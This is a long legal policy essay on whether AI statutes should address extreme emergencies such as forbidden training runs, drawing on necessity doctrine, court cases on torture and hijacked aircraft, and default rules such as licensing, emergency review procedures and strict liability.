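A state that cannot justify sabotage as self-defence might plead necessity instead, which does not require the other state to have done anything wrong. Under Article 25 of the International Law Commission's 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. It must not seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which the duty is owed, or of the international community as a whole. The plea also fails if the broken rule excludes it, or if the state relying on it contributed to the emergency.

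Necessity would almost certainly not excuse a missile strike. Article 26 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility rules out the plea for breaches of peremptory norms, and the Commission counts the ban on aggression among them. The plea might be available for covert sabotage that was an unlawful intervention but not a use of force. A government that ordered a training run at home would seldom need it, because no treaty in force bans such runs, although the customary duty to prevent serious harm to other states might apply. Companies cannot invoke necessity under Article 25 and would have to look for a defence in national law.

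The leading case is the dispute over the Danube dams. Hungary had agreed to build them in a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia, but stopped work in 1989, saying that the project endangered the environment and Budapest's drinking water. In its 1997 judgment in the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case, the International Court of Justice accepted that necessity is part of customary law and that Hungary's concerns related to an essential interest. But the Court rejected the plea because the dangers Hungary feared were too uncertain and it could have dealt with them in other ways, such as treating the river water or adding gravel to the riverbed. The Court also held that Hungary had helped bring the situation about, since it had signed the treaty and then asked for the work to go faster only months before stopping it.

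The judges said that a distant peril could count as imminent if, at the relevant moment, its arrival was already certain and inevitable. This helps a government that fears an AI system still years away, but the government would need to prove that its rival was going to succeed and that this success would destroy it. Specialists cannot agree on either point.

A race would also make the other conditions hard to meet. A state that wanted to break a treaty limit on training would have to show that defences, negotiation and export controls could not protect it, even at much greater expense. If the training run might escape human control, it would endanger an essential interest of every other state. And a government that had spent years racing would have contributed to the emergency it cited, much as Hungary had.

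The plea would better suit a country with no frontier developers. Such a country might have solid evidence that a foreign company is about to lose control of its model, and disrupt the run with a cyberattack that causes no physical damage. It would not have contributed to the danger, and stopping the run would protect other states too. But even this country would struggle to obtain the evidence in time, and Article 27 leaves open whether it would owe compensation for any losses it caused.

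A related plea, *force majeure*, covers events beyond a state's control that make it impossible to comply with a rule. Albader (2023) argues in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict* that the plea cannot excuse unintended harm by autonomous weapons. A state that knowingly trained a system it might not be able to control would have an even weaker claim to the plea, because it had assumed the risk.

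In 1997 the Court also said that a state pleading necessity is "not the sole judge" of whether it meets the conditions. The nuclear opinion, fourteen months earlier, had left unclear who decides whether a state's survival is at stake. The 1997 judgment does not settle that, because self-defence is a separate plea. Still, it is hard to see why a government should have to answer to outside judges for stopping work on a dam but not for a decision that could endanger everyone.

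States could settle some of this by treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a model treaty, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. It presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. It also provides for "Protective Actions" as a last resort, after a process for resolving disputes. A member that exceeded the limit would find it very hard to plead necessity, because it had already agreed that such runs threaten everyone. But the treaty could not take away the rights of countries that did not join, so a missile strike on one of their data centres would still need a justification under the UN Charter.

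## What are the arguments for and against leaving the extreme case open?

Lawyers have defended leaving the law silent on extreme cases, or something close to it, in debates about nuclear weapons, terrorism and torture. Their arguments need some adjustment to apply to AI companies.

### Lawmakers know too little

One argument for leaving the extreme case open is that a rule written in advance has to describe the cases it covers, and nobody can yet describe the emergencies that advanced AI might cause. A wrong description could be worse than none, because officials would be stuck with it during a crisis.

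Oren Gross (2003) makes the point more generally in *Chaos and Rules*, an article on emergency powers written after the September 11 attacks. He argues that general rules presuppose a normal state of affairs, and that nobody can list in advance all the ways it might break down. He compares this to catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems that change smoothly until they suddenly jump. The theory shows that the rules describing a system's normal behaviour stop applying when it jumps, but does not predict when a jump will come or what will follow it. Gross takes part of this argument from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi Party, but rejects Schmitt's conclusion that no norm can apply to chaos.

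Some philosophers have left a similar gap in their theories. Robert Nozick treated individual rights as limits on what people may do to one another, but wrote that he hoped "largely to avoid" the question of whether they hold in a catastrophe. A philosopher can leave the question open because nobody is waiting for an answer, but a company that receives an emergency request from its government has to decide how to respond.

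The argument that lawmakers cannot foresee the extreme case has some force for AI, because an emergency clause written around cyberattacks might not cover an engineered virus. But they can still say who decides, what that person must be satisfied of and how long any permission lasts. Israel's Penal Law contains a rule of roughly this kind, which does not list the dangers it covers. It excuses an act "immediately necessary" to save someone's life, liberty, body or property from a substantial danger of serious harm, if there was no other way to avoid the harm.

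A defender of the gap could reply that broad wording only passes the problem to whoever applies it. In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999), a case about the interrogation of suspected terrorists, the Supreme Court of Israel was prepared to stretch "immediate" to cover a bomb set to explode in a few weeks, as long as the explosion was certain. Even so, officials who rely on a broad test have to explain how the facts meet it, which they would not have to do if they relied on a statute's silence.

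The legal scholars Kremnitzer and Segev, whom the Court quoted, agreed that a necessity defence exists because nobody can set accurate rules for emergencies whose circumstances are "varied and unexpected". But they thought it a poor way to regulate a known situation that may happen again. Companies and governments could claim an AI emergency with every new generation of models. Legislators would have earlier claims to learn from, so the argument that they cannot foresee such emergencies would get weaker each time.

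### A written exception may spread

Another argument is that people treat written permission as approval, and that emergency powers tend to grow and outlast the emergency. If so, a clause letting officials approve a forbidden training run in extreme cases would soon make such runs ordinary, and lawmakers would do better to leave it out.

One of Gross's historical examples began in August 1988, when a bomb killed eight British soldiers on a military bus in County Tyrone, Northern Ireland. The British government responded with measures that included limits on suspects' right to silence. Ministers spoke of terrorism, but the order they made covered every criminal suspect in Northern Ireland. In 1994 Parliament enacted almost the same provisions for England and Wales. Gross observes that people who had accepted the limits in one part of the country struggled to oppose them in another.

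His other main example is the emergency regulations that the British authorities in Palestine issued in 1945. Jewish lawyers there condemned them as arbitrary rule, but Israel kept them after independence. In 1951 Menachem Begin, then leader of the opposition, called them Nazi, tyrannical and immoral. When Begin became prime minister, his government reformed the powers of detention but said that a state under siege could not give up special measures. Almost all the regulations were still in force when Gross wrote in 2003.

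In a small example from the AI industry, Anthropic replaced its exception for an "extreme emergency" with a much broader one within thirteen months, though competition explains the change better than the wording does.

The Northern Irish order spread partly because its drafters never confined it to terrorism. A narrower clause with an expiry date might not have spread. Gross doubts this, because legislatures often renew temporary powers, and he cites research showing that American presidents sidestepped the limits Congress put in its 1977 law on economic emergencies. Anyone drafting an AI exception would face the same problem. But unwritten exceptions can spread too, as the aftermath of the Israeli ruling suggests, and they leave a parliament with no clause to repeal or amend.

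### Koskenniemi's defence of silence

Martti Koskenniemi, a Finnish international lawyer, had a deeper reason for wanting the law to be silent. He thought using nuclear weapons against innocent people was obviously wrong, and worried that lawyers would weaken that conviction by arguing for it. *Faith, Identity, and the Killing of the Innocent* (1997) begins with international lawyers' view of themselves as being on the side of reason against passion.

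1. People are more certain that it is wrong to massacre the innocent than they are of any legal argument for that conclusion.
2. A lawyer who bases the prohibition on treaties and custom makes it depend on something less certain, which another lawyer can dispute.
3. A lawyer who weighs the deaths against the military advantage turns a massacre into a technical problem, and so makes it easier to contemplate.
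4. On this question, a court therefore does better to stay silent and leave room for people's moral revulsion.

The third step transfers most easily to AI. Suppose a statute let a company run a 5 per cent risk of losing control of a model if the government put the risk of inaction at 10 per cent. People who would have been appalled at gambling with everyone's lives might instead argue about whether the risk of losing control was really 6 per cent. Several laws and bills already define catastrophe by a number of deaths, but they use that definition to trigger safety duties rather than to permit anything.

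Aznar-Gómez (1999), in *The 1996 Nuclear Weapons Advisory Opinion and Non Liquet in International Law*, calls the Court's refusal a "false non liquet" that was really a *non decet* ("it is not fitting"). He thinks the law already contained a limit that no one could cross, essential respect for human beings, and criticises the judges for not ranking the interests in front of them. He also quotes Fitzmaurice, who thought that judges should resolve this kind of tension by grading and balancing known principles, and that it does not show a gap in the law. This suggests that if revulsion at mass killing is as certain as Koskenniemi believed, judges could have treated it as a reason for an answer.

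It is also doubtful that silence leaves room for conscience. Judge Guillaume took the Court's silence in 1996 to mean that states were free to act, and military lawyers still have to advise on targets whether or not a court has ruled. An absolute ban, such as the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, would avoid the weighing of lives at least as well as silence does, because it leaves nothing to weigh. Koskenniemi could answer that lawyers would still have to interpret the ban.

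His first premise is the weak one when applied to AI. Nearly everyone is horrified by the idea of burning a city, but starting a training run looks like ordinary office work, and whether it is wrong depends on disputed estimates of risk. If the law leaves the extreme case open, there may be little moral feeling to take its place.

### Breaking the law openly

Another argument for leaving the extreme case open is that rules, though useful, are unlikely to hold in the worst case. Governments that fear destruction will break any ban. Each breach weakens respect for the law, so lawmakers should not extend a ban to a case in which they expect governments to break it. On this view, nobody would intend to obey an AI statute that forbade emergency training runs without exception.

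Gross agrees that governments will break the ban, and writes that anyone who believes otherwise is naive or a hypocrite. But he concludes that the ban should stay. Under his Extra-Legal Measures model, an official who thinks a catastrophe leaves no choice should break the law, admit it publicly and let the public decide what happens next.

Gross gives the example of a suspect who has hidden a bomb in a crowded shopping mall and will not say where. He assumes that the police will torture her. Under his proposal, the law would still forbid torture absolutely, and the police would have to confess to a crime. They should not deny the torture, call it something milder, claim that necessity made it legal, or ask a judge for a warrant beforehand. Voters and their representatives could then prosecute them, force them from office or approve what they did. They might approve by passing a law that protects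 the officers from liability, or by re-electing a leader who had authorised the torture. The suspect might still receive compensation.

Gross separates two questions that he takes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. The "obvious question" is what to do, and the "tragic question" is whether any available option is free of serious wrong. John Locke merged them in his theory of prerogative power, under which a ruler who breaks the law for the public good acts legitimately from the start. Under Gross's model, an official who breaks the law may have done the most useful thing and still have done wrong, and cannot be sure of forgiveness. That uncertainty is meant to make officials hesitate before breaking the law.

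This model does not require a gap in the law, because a court would clearly rule that an emergency training run was illegal. Justice Joseph Story described a similar division of labour in an 1824 case about the seizure of a ship. He expected the legislature to protect an official who had acted in a justified emergency, while the courts could decide only whether someone had broken the law and, if so, compensate the victim.

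Gross takes seriously the objection that official crime breeds contempt for the law. Justice Louis Brandeis gave this warning in 1928, writing that a government "teaches the whole people by its example". Officials who get away with breaking the law once may also want to do it again. *Secrets and Lies* summarises related objections from the legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus, who thinks Gross's model misunderstands the rule of law, underrates what a constitutional system can do in a crisis, and overrates the ability and willingness of a frightened public to control its officials. Gross replies that officials in established democracies will feel uneasy about acting illegally, and that having to explain themselves afterwards will restrain them further.

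His reply depends on openness, which would be hard to achieve with AI. A government that orders a training run because a rival is close to a dangerous system will not want the rival to know. It might not admit breaking the law for years, if ever. The people who break the law would also include engineers and executives, whom voters cannot remove. A legislature could pass a law to protect them, but it might have to do so without learning exactly what they had built. His approach is more plausible for an emergency release of weights, which cannot be kept secret.

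### Different rules for the public and the courts

Dan-Cohen (1984), in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, distinguishes conduct rules, which are addressed to the public, from decision rules, which are addressed to judges. "Let no man steal" is a conduct rule, and an instruction to punish convicted thieves is a decision rule. He traces the distinction to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Dan-Cohen argues that the two kinds of rule need not match, although most people assume they must, and that lawmakers have to choose how closely to connect them.

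He asks readers to imagine the public and the officials in separate soundproof rooms, which he calls "acoustic separation". Lawmakers could then give each group its own rules. If the law excuses a person who commits a crime under duress, such as a death threat, other people may give in to threats more easily. If it does not, a court may have to punish someone for doing what the judge would have done too. In the imaginary world, lawmakers can avoid this choice by telling the public never to commit the crime and telling judges to excuse people who committed it under duress.

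Real societies have only partial separation, but Dan-Cohen thinks the law sometimes makes use of it. He does not necessarily approve of the practice. An AI law could try something similar. The statute would forbid companies to exceed the limit, with no exceptions, so they would plan as though no excuse existed, but prosecutors and judges could still spare someone who had acted in a real emergency.

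This works best when the public pays little attention to what courts do, but frontier AI companies pay a great deal. There are only a handful of them, and their lawyers would read every ruling and guideline. A government asking for a forbidden run would probably tell the company about the excuse. Dan-Cohen wonders in a footnote whether people could guess the decision rules from the outcomes of cases, and every frontier developer would know about the excuse after one acquittal.

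### Does uncertainty make everyone careful?

Another argument for leaving the extreme case open resembles the argument for nuclear ambiguity. A company that knows exactly when it may break a safety rule will prepare to meet the conditions, and a rival state that knows the company's government will never allow a breach can plan accordingly. If the law leaves both uncertain, both have reason to hold back.

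However, deterring a rival requires only that the rival be unsure what a government will do. Even with a clear ban, others may wonder whether the government would repeal or break it in a crisis. Legal uncertainty mainly affects people inside the country, and it affects them unequally. Suppose two companies are both advised that a court might or might not excuse an emergency training run. The more cautious company waits, while the other starts training and may also win the contract if the government is grateful. The legal uncertainty then puts the company that lawmakers would most want to be in charge at a disadvantage.

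A defender of ambiguity could borrow from Gross by making the prohibition certain but the punishment uncertain. That would give the cautious company a reason to think its competitor was breaking the law, and perhaps a way to take it to court. But it would do little to stop someone confident of being forgiven.

### Leaving it to politics

The last argument for leaving the extreme case open is that politicians should decide it, not judges. Whether to risk many lives to save a state is a question of values on which lawyers have no special knowledge, and the public cannot vote judges out if they get it wrong. Judge Vereshchetin defended the Court's refusal to decide in 1996 partly on the ground that states should fill the gap themselves. Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, makes a related case in *Law and Its Limits Left of Launch* (2022). He argues that the use or threat of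 nuclear weapons can be legal, and that campaigners should not try to expand the 1996 opinion. He thinks security planning and diplomacy are better suited to disarmament than legal advocacy, which could even be counterproductive.

This is a reasonable argument for judges to be modest, but it does not support silence in a statute, because legislators are politicians. If they leave the emergency out, the choice passes to whoever is in office and to the company's management, and later to the judges who, on this argument, should stay out of it. A parliament that would rather decide during the crisis can reserve the decision for itself or for a committee, but it has to write that into the statute.

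Gaps in the law can also last because governments have a political reason to deny them. HuffPost explained during the debate over a nuclear ban that admitting a gap would in practice have meant admitting a need to fill it, so governments content with the existing law preferred to say that no gap existed. Officials who like having discretion over AI would have the same reason to call the law complete.

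### Interrogations in Israel

The Israeli judgment of 1999 is a good test of these arguments because the judges refused to authorise an act in advance but left open the possibility of excusing it later. The General Security Service, Israel's domestic intelligence agency, had been using physical force on suspects under internal directives. Interrogators shook some of them violently by the upper body, and one man died afterwards. They tied others to a low, tilted chair with a sack over the head and loud music playing. The government said these methods had prevented attacks, at a time when terrorists had killed 121 people in less than two and a half years.

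The government's lawyers relied on the necessity defence. They argued that if a court would excuse an interrogator who used force to find a ticking bomb, his superiors could tell him beforehand when to use it. All nine judges disagreed. President Aharon Barak wrote that necessity concerns an individual's "improvised reaction to an unpredictable event". The defence can spare a person from punishment, but it cannot give an agency a power or justify standing instructions. Only a statute could do that, and no such statute existed.

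The Supreme Court of Israel left several matters undecided. It did not say whether any particular interrogator would escape conviction, leaving individual cases to the attorney general and the criminal courts. It was willing to assume that the defence could cover state officials and ticking bombs, but acknowledged that both points were open to debate. It did not rule on whether courts could use evidence obtained by force. It took no position on whether the Knesset, Israel's parliament, should authorise such methods, but warned that any law would have to meet constitutional limits. It did rule that interrogators had no authority to use such methods on the day of the judgment.

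One judge, Yaakov Kedmi, agreed with the result but could not accept that the state should be helpless in a ticking-bomb case. He proposed suspending the judgment for a year while the Knesset considered legislation. During that year, the agency could have used exceptional methods in such cases with the attorney general's explicit permission. His colleagues did not adopt the proposal.

Later events in Israel weaken the hope that an unwritten exception will stay exceptional. The attorney general issued guidelines on when interrogators could expect to avoid prosecution, and the agency then wrote its own on whom to consult, and who must approve, before using "special methods". In 2017 the Court upheld the attorney general's guidelines, on the understanding that no method could amount to torture. According to Lawfare, petitioners in *Tbeish v. Attorney General* (2018) objected that the guidelines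 amounted to the advance permission the Court had forbidden, but the Court rejected their challenge. Yuval Shany, an Israeli international lawyer, has criticised the agency for applying the exception to dangers that are uncertain and distant in time, and so fall short of Barak's ticking bomb.

In Dan-Cohen's terms, the interrogators had learned the decision rule and turned it into a conduct rule. An AI law that left emergencies to a later necessity defence could develop in the same way. Government lawyers would write guidelines on which training runs qualified, companies would ask for confirmation in advance, and within a few years there would be an approval procedure that no parliament had debated. The defence would also fit badly from the start, because it is meant for improvised reactions and a training run that takes months to prepare is hardly that.

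### Hijacked aircraft in Germany

German legislators wrote a rule for their extreme case. A 2005 law allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft that someone intended to use as a weapon against human lives, if nothing else could avert the immediate danger. *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), a Federal Constitutional Court press release, reports that the court struck down the rule.

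The judges held that the federal parliament had no power to pass the rule, because the German constitution did not allow the federal government to use military weapons against disasters and grave accidents. They also held that the rule violated the right to life and human dignity, because the state would be shooting down the plane and deliberately killing innocent passengers and crew to save other people.

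The second ground applied only to people on board "who are not participants in the crime", in the words of an official translation of the Federal Constitutional Court's ruling. Dignity did not protect hijackers from the consequences of their own attack, so this ground did not apply to a plane carrying only hijackers. The court also struck down the rule for such planes, but only because the federal parliament lacked the power to make it.

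The German court expressly left two questions open. The first was how criminal courts should treat a minister or pilot who shot down a passenger plane anyway. The second was whether citizens might have to give up their lives if that were the only way to save the state from an attack meant to destroy it. This is very close to the question that the International Court of Justice could not answer ten years earlier, but the German judges could decide their case without answering it because the law before them dealt with lesser attacks.

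The ruling weakens the case for Koskenniemi's fear that lawyers who discuss mass killing will end up weighing lives, since these judges discussed it and refused to do so. The government's response gives some support to the claim that governments will break a ban. In 2007 the defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, said he would order a shoot-down regardless, relying on an emergency beyond the written law. Gross wants officials to break the law openly, but he imagines them confessing afterwards. A minister who announces in advance that he will break the law more or less restores the exception the Court had just removed.

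The dignity argument applies to AI only in limited cases. It would count heavily against a release that a government knew would kill identifiable people. But most emergency training runs would impose an uncertain risk on everyone, and states lawfully impose smaller risks whenever they approve a chemical plant or a motorway. A court would need another principle to decide when such a risk is too large.

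### Who judges the emergency?

Judges Koroma and Shahabuddeen complained in 1996 that a state would decide for itself whether its survival was at stake. In an AI emergency, the same few people would probably hold the intelligence about the rival, want the new model, and decide whether the danger was great enough to justify it. Even if they are honest, people who have spent years worrying about a rival will tend to read ambiguous evidence as confirmation, and nobody outside the group will have seen that evidence.

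Some defenders of a gap would say that this is unavoidable, since somebody has to act first in any emergency. That is true, but whoever acts first need not be the final judge of whether the action was justified. In a world trade dispute from 2019, even a loosely worded exception allowed some outside review. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory, and relied on a treaty clause that lets a state take whatever action "it considers necessary" for its essential security in an emergency. The panel gave Russia wide discretion over what was necessary, but held that the panel itself could decide whether there had been an emergency. It found that there had been, and Russia won. The United States, which was not a party to the dispute, maintained that panels could not review such claims at all. The clause gave the panel a condition to check, whereas a statute that is silent about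 emergencies gives a reviewing judge none, except those of any general defence found elsewhere in the law.

A gap is also unfair to the people who have to carry out the order. An engineer asked to start a forbidden run would not know whether she would be committing a crime by starting it or defying a lawful order by refusing. Large companies can buy legal advice, but a junior employee usually relies on lawyers who work for the company. The German pilots had this problem. After Jung's announcement, the head of an association of fighter crews advised its members not to obey an order to shoot down a passenger plane.

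Dan-Cohen points out that nobody is likely to complain when a court is more lenient than the published rule, because no one is disappointed to escape punishment. That answers part of the objection about fair notice, but it does not help someone who made great sacrifices to obey a strict rule and then saw a court excuse someone else for breaking it. And if the law leaves the prohibition itself open, so that people cannot tell whether an act is forbidden, a court might surprise them with a conviction, although judges who read criminal laws narrowly should usually avoid that.

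### Judging afterwards

Gross's model and the Israeli necessity defence both depend on someone examining the act later. This can work when the harm is limited. An interrogator can go to prison, and a surviving suspect can receive compensation, though no judgment could help the man who died after being shaken. If an AI system escaped human control, or someone used published weights to start a pandemic, there might be no functioning court, and a conviction might achieve little.

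The threat of later punishment would also deter officials least when the stakes were highest. The threat of prison will not deter an official who sincerely believes the country is about to be destroyed, whether or not that belief is correct.

Later review would also mislead people when a gamble succeeded by luck. Suppose a government takes ten gambles, each with a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. The country has only about a 35 per cent chance of surviving all ten, but if it does, its judges and voters will see ten emergencies that ended well. They may conclude that the officials had good judgement and ratify the next gamble more readily. Gross expects uncertainty about ratification to restrain officials, but a run of luck would weaken that restraint.

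Later review is more useful for a training run than for the use of nuclear weapons, because a court that finds there was no real emergency can order the company to delete any weights it has kept secure.

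## Which default rules could fill the gap, and how do they compare?

A default rule is written in advance and governs a case unless a named authority decides otherwise. Legislators who do not want to leave the law on AI emergencies open can choose from at least five kinds of default rule, each with a model in existing law.

| Rule | What happens if nobody decides otherwise | Model |
|---|---|---|
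| Permission unless prohibited | The company may go ahead | The usual reading of the *Lotus* case |
| Prohibition unless licensed | The company must wait | Aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants |
| General principle | The company must respect the principle | The Martens Clause in the laws of war |
| Emergency procedure | The company must wait, but a named official can approve quickly and for a short time | Emergency use of unapproved medicines |
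| Strict liability | The company may go ahead but must pay for any harm | Nuclear accidents and falling satellites |

A statute can combine these default rules. It could ban training above a threshold, let an official approve exceptions, and make the company pay for any harm that follows.

### Permission and licensing

A permissive rule is useful in an emergency because it doesn't require any official to act in time. Some of its supporters also think it is too early for anything stricter. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who argues that AI's benefits are certain while its existential risks are not, and that regulators should wait until they know more. Waiting works well when mistakes are easy to correct, but nobody can recall a model's weights once a company has published them. A government that wanted an emergency training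 run would also find McGinnis's argument awkward, because the danger from a rival's AI may be too speculative to justify an emergency if the danger from AI in general is too speculative to justify a ban.

Under a licensing rule, a company needs approval before it acts. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers requiring approval at three points: before a company trains a model, before it releases the weights, and before it sells access through its own servers. One precedent it uses is the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies an aircraft's design and separately certifies a factory to make copies of it. The same division would suit AI, because a regulator could allow a company to train a model without allowing it to distribute copies.

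*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a gradual route to licensing. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs. Later they might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear plant operators do. Eventually they might have to wait for approval, as they would before a rocket launch. The run should not happen unless the regulator can be assured that the risk is low enough. This default places the burden of uncertainty on the developer in ordinary times, but on the whole country in a real emergency.

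Chips could enforce such a rule. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes processors that block very large training runs without a cryptographic licence. The licensing authority could make each licence expire after a short time and decline to renew it, or issue one for a single risky run. This partly answers the objection that governments will break any ban when they fear destruction, because a government with sole control of the authority could simply order a licence, but not if it shared control with other countries.

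McGinnis treats uncertainty as a reason to wait before regulating, whereas *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a broad ban because nobody knows how much further progress would produce superintelligence. Members would have to avoid any work that materially advances towards it, though they could do some less dangerous work under international supervision.

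### The Martens Clause

Legislators could instead write a general principle for cases that no specific rule covers. The best-known example comes from the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, where delegates could not agree on how to treat civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. The large military powers wanted to be able to execute them, while smaller states wanted to treat them as lawful combatants. The Russian delegate, Fyodor Martens, tried to get round the deadlock by proposing a declaration that people in cases the treaty did not cover would remain "under the protection and empire of the principles of international law", which result from established usage, the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience.

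Lawyers have never agreed on what the Martens Clause does. Ticehurst (1997), in *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict*, lists three readings. The narrowest is that the clause is only a reminder to states that customary law still applies alongside treaties. A wider reading is that an act is not lawful merely because no treaty forbids it. The widest is that humanity and public conscience are themselves standards for judging what armies do.

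The dispute mattered in 1996. Britain accepted that the lack of a treaty ban did not make nuclear weapons lawful, but it insisted that a prohibition had to come from custom and that without one a state was free to act. Russia called the Martens clause redundant because the treaties of 1949 and 1977 had completed the laws of war. Ticehurst replies that those treaties repeated the clause. Judge Shahabuddeen thought the clause would not be a rule if it were only a reminder. He pointed out that in 1899 the Belgian delegate had dropped his objections to parts of the treaty once the conference adopted Martens's declaration, so the delegate must have thought it gave real protection. Shahabuddeen looked to General Assembly resolutions for evidence of the public conscience and concluded that it rejected nuclear weapons in all circumstances.

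Cançado Trindade wrote in a Peruvian human rights case that the clause does not allow for a non liquet (*Concurring Opinion of Judge A.A. Cançado Trindade*, 2001). The 1996 opinion is evidence against this, at least as a description of what judges do. The Court cited the clause and praised it as an effective way to deal with new military technology, but still refused to reach a conclusion.

In Articles of War's *Study 2.0 Featuring the Martens Clause*, Paulina Rob describes one reading of the clause as a "reverse *Lotus* principle", under which states should not be assumed to be free wherever treaties and custom are silent. She adds that this reading leaves open how to fill the gap. The International Committee of the Red Cross left the clause out of its 2005 study of customary humanitarian law because its content was still in dispute.

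A similar clause in an AI statute might require companies and officials to protect human life and avoid irreversible harm even where no specific rule applies. Courts would have some material to draw on. Just Security's *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty* argues that AI "does not exist in a legal vacuum", because general international rules already apply to it and due diligence can inform what people expect of states and companies. The clause would also rule out Judge Guillaume's inference that a party is free to act where the law is unclear.

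But it would not tell anyone what to do in an emergency. The British lawyer Christopher Greenwood objected that "the public conscience" is too vague to support a separate legal rule. His objection is stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons, since people disagree about whether large training runs are dangerous at all. A company could start a run and its engineers could refuse to take part, both sincerely claiming to protect life.

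### Naming who decides

A procedure has to specify who decides, on what evidence, for how long and with what report afterwards, but it doesn't have to describe every emergency.

American medicines law is a good model. Once the health secretary has declared an emergency, the Food and Drug Administration may allow an unapproved medicine if it is reasonable to believe that it may work, its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and no adequate approved alternative is available. In March 2020 the agency allowed hydroxychloroquine for some COVID-19 patients on limited evidence. It withdrew permission in June after concluding the drug was unlikely to work.

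Under American law, the attorney general can order foreign-intelligence surveillance in an emergency without a court's permission, but must apply to a special court within seven days. If the judge refuses, the surveillance has to stop.

Article 5.7 of the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, which Druzin and colleagues quote, lets a government provisionally restrict imports when evidence is incomplete, based on the information it has. The government must then look for better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because this rule lets governments restrict something on incomplete evidence, while an AI emergency would require them to allow something. Mistakenly allowing something may also be harder to undo than an unnecessary import ban, because a government cannot take back published model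 weights.

For AI, the reviewer might be a judge or a small panel with security clearance, outside the agency that wants the model, so that the agency would not decide for itself whether there was an emergency. The government would submit its intelligence about the rival, and the company would submit its estimate of what the model could do and its plan for keeping the weights safe. Permission might last two weeks, after which the company would have to reapply. The reviewer would report to a parliamentary committee.

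A procedure still needs a rule for what happens if the reviewer does not answer in time. If silence counts as refusal, the procedure is a ban with exceptions. If it counts as approval, a company could get permission by applying when reviewers are unlikely to answer in time, such as on a holiday weekend. Reviewers may also come to approve nearly everything, particularly when the officials asking for permission control the evidence.

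### Paying for the harm

A strict liability rule lets a company act but makes it pay for any damage, even if it took reasonable care. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a steamship's crew kept it tied to a dock in Duluth during a violent storm, replacing the ropes as they wore through. The waves threw the ship against the dock, damaging the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the crew had been right to stay, but that the shipowner had to pay the dock's owners $500. The court thus treated whether the act was justified and who should pay for the damage as separate questions, which a criminal ban cannot easily do.

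States also apply strict liability to dangerous technology. Under a 1972 treaty, a country that launches a satellite is liable for any damage it causes on the ground, even if no one was careless. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million. Nuclear plant operators are usually liable without fault too, often with a cap and compulsory insurance. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), a paper on liability for cross-border AI harm, cites studies of nuclear liability.

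Druzin and colleagues add that a developer who builds a system despite a grave risk, without being able to predict what it will do, should bear more responsibility for it. Under that rule, a developer could not excuse an accident as unforeseeable, but the rule does not help if the damage exceeds what the company can pay. A company worth $100 billion has no more to lose from a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion than from one that costs $100 billion. Compulsory insurance would help with moderate accidents, because insurers would want to inspect the safeguards before selling a policy.

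### Rules that make people talk

The company and the government usually know far more about a claimed emergency than the legislature does. One theory of contract law suggests choosing the default rule based on this difference in knowledge.

Courts often fill gaps in contracts with the term most people would have chosen. In 1989 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner noticed that some default rules instead set a term that at least one side would not want, and called these *penalty defaults*. In the English case of *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), a carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late, leaving the mill idle. The court held that the carrier did not have to pay for the lost profits, because he had no reason to know that the mill could not run without the part. This rule penalizes customers who stay silent, so a customer with a lot at stake has a reason to tell the carrier before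 they agree on a price. The carrier can then charge more or take more care.

Karkkainen (2006), in *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation*, extends the theory from contracts to pollution and wildlife law. A regulatory penalty default sets a harsh rule but lets a company escape it by getting approval for an alternative. Ideally, the regulator approves only alternatives that protect the environment at least as well as the harsh rule. His examples include the US Endangered Species Act, which forbids people to harm protected animals. A landowner who wants to build on the animals' habitat can apply for a permit, but must submit a plan that explains the expected harm and how to limit it.

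A ban on emergency training runs, with a procedure for approving exceptions, could work in a similar way. The government would have to show the reviewer its intelligence about the rival, and the company would have to explain what its model might do. If the law left the gap open, they would have reason to withhold this information, because anyone who disclosed a weakness in their case would only give others a reason to stop them.

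The Endangered Species Act also shows how a security exception can undo the incentive to disclose information. A federal committee can exempt government projects from some of the Act's duties, and it must do so if the defence secretary finds an exemption necessary for national security. The secretary then has little reason to disclose anything beyond that finding. The broad defence exclusions in AI law have much the same effect.

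Penalty defaults have critics. Boardman (2013), in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, notes that leading scholars disagree about which rules, if any, count as penalty defaults. People also cannot respond to a rule they have never heard of, though this is a small problem when the rule applies to a few large AI companies that employ many lawyers. Legislators may also have left a gap on purpose because they could not agree, in which case a definite default would impose a result they had avoided.

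A more serious difference is who bears the penalty. In *Hadley v Baxendale*, it fell on the miller who had not spoken up. If a security agency withheld its evidence in a real AI emergency, the ban would stay in place and the whole population would suffer. A legislature could reduce this danger by letting officials submit classified evidence in secret and making the reviewer available at any hour.

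### Does international law already require a rule?

Legislators may be less free to leave extreme cases open than these comparisons suggest. Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction.

1. Experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, but the risk is not zero and the damage would be irreversible.
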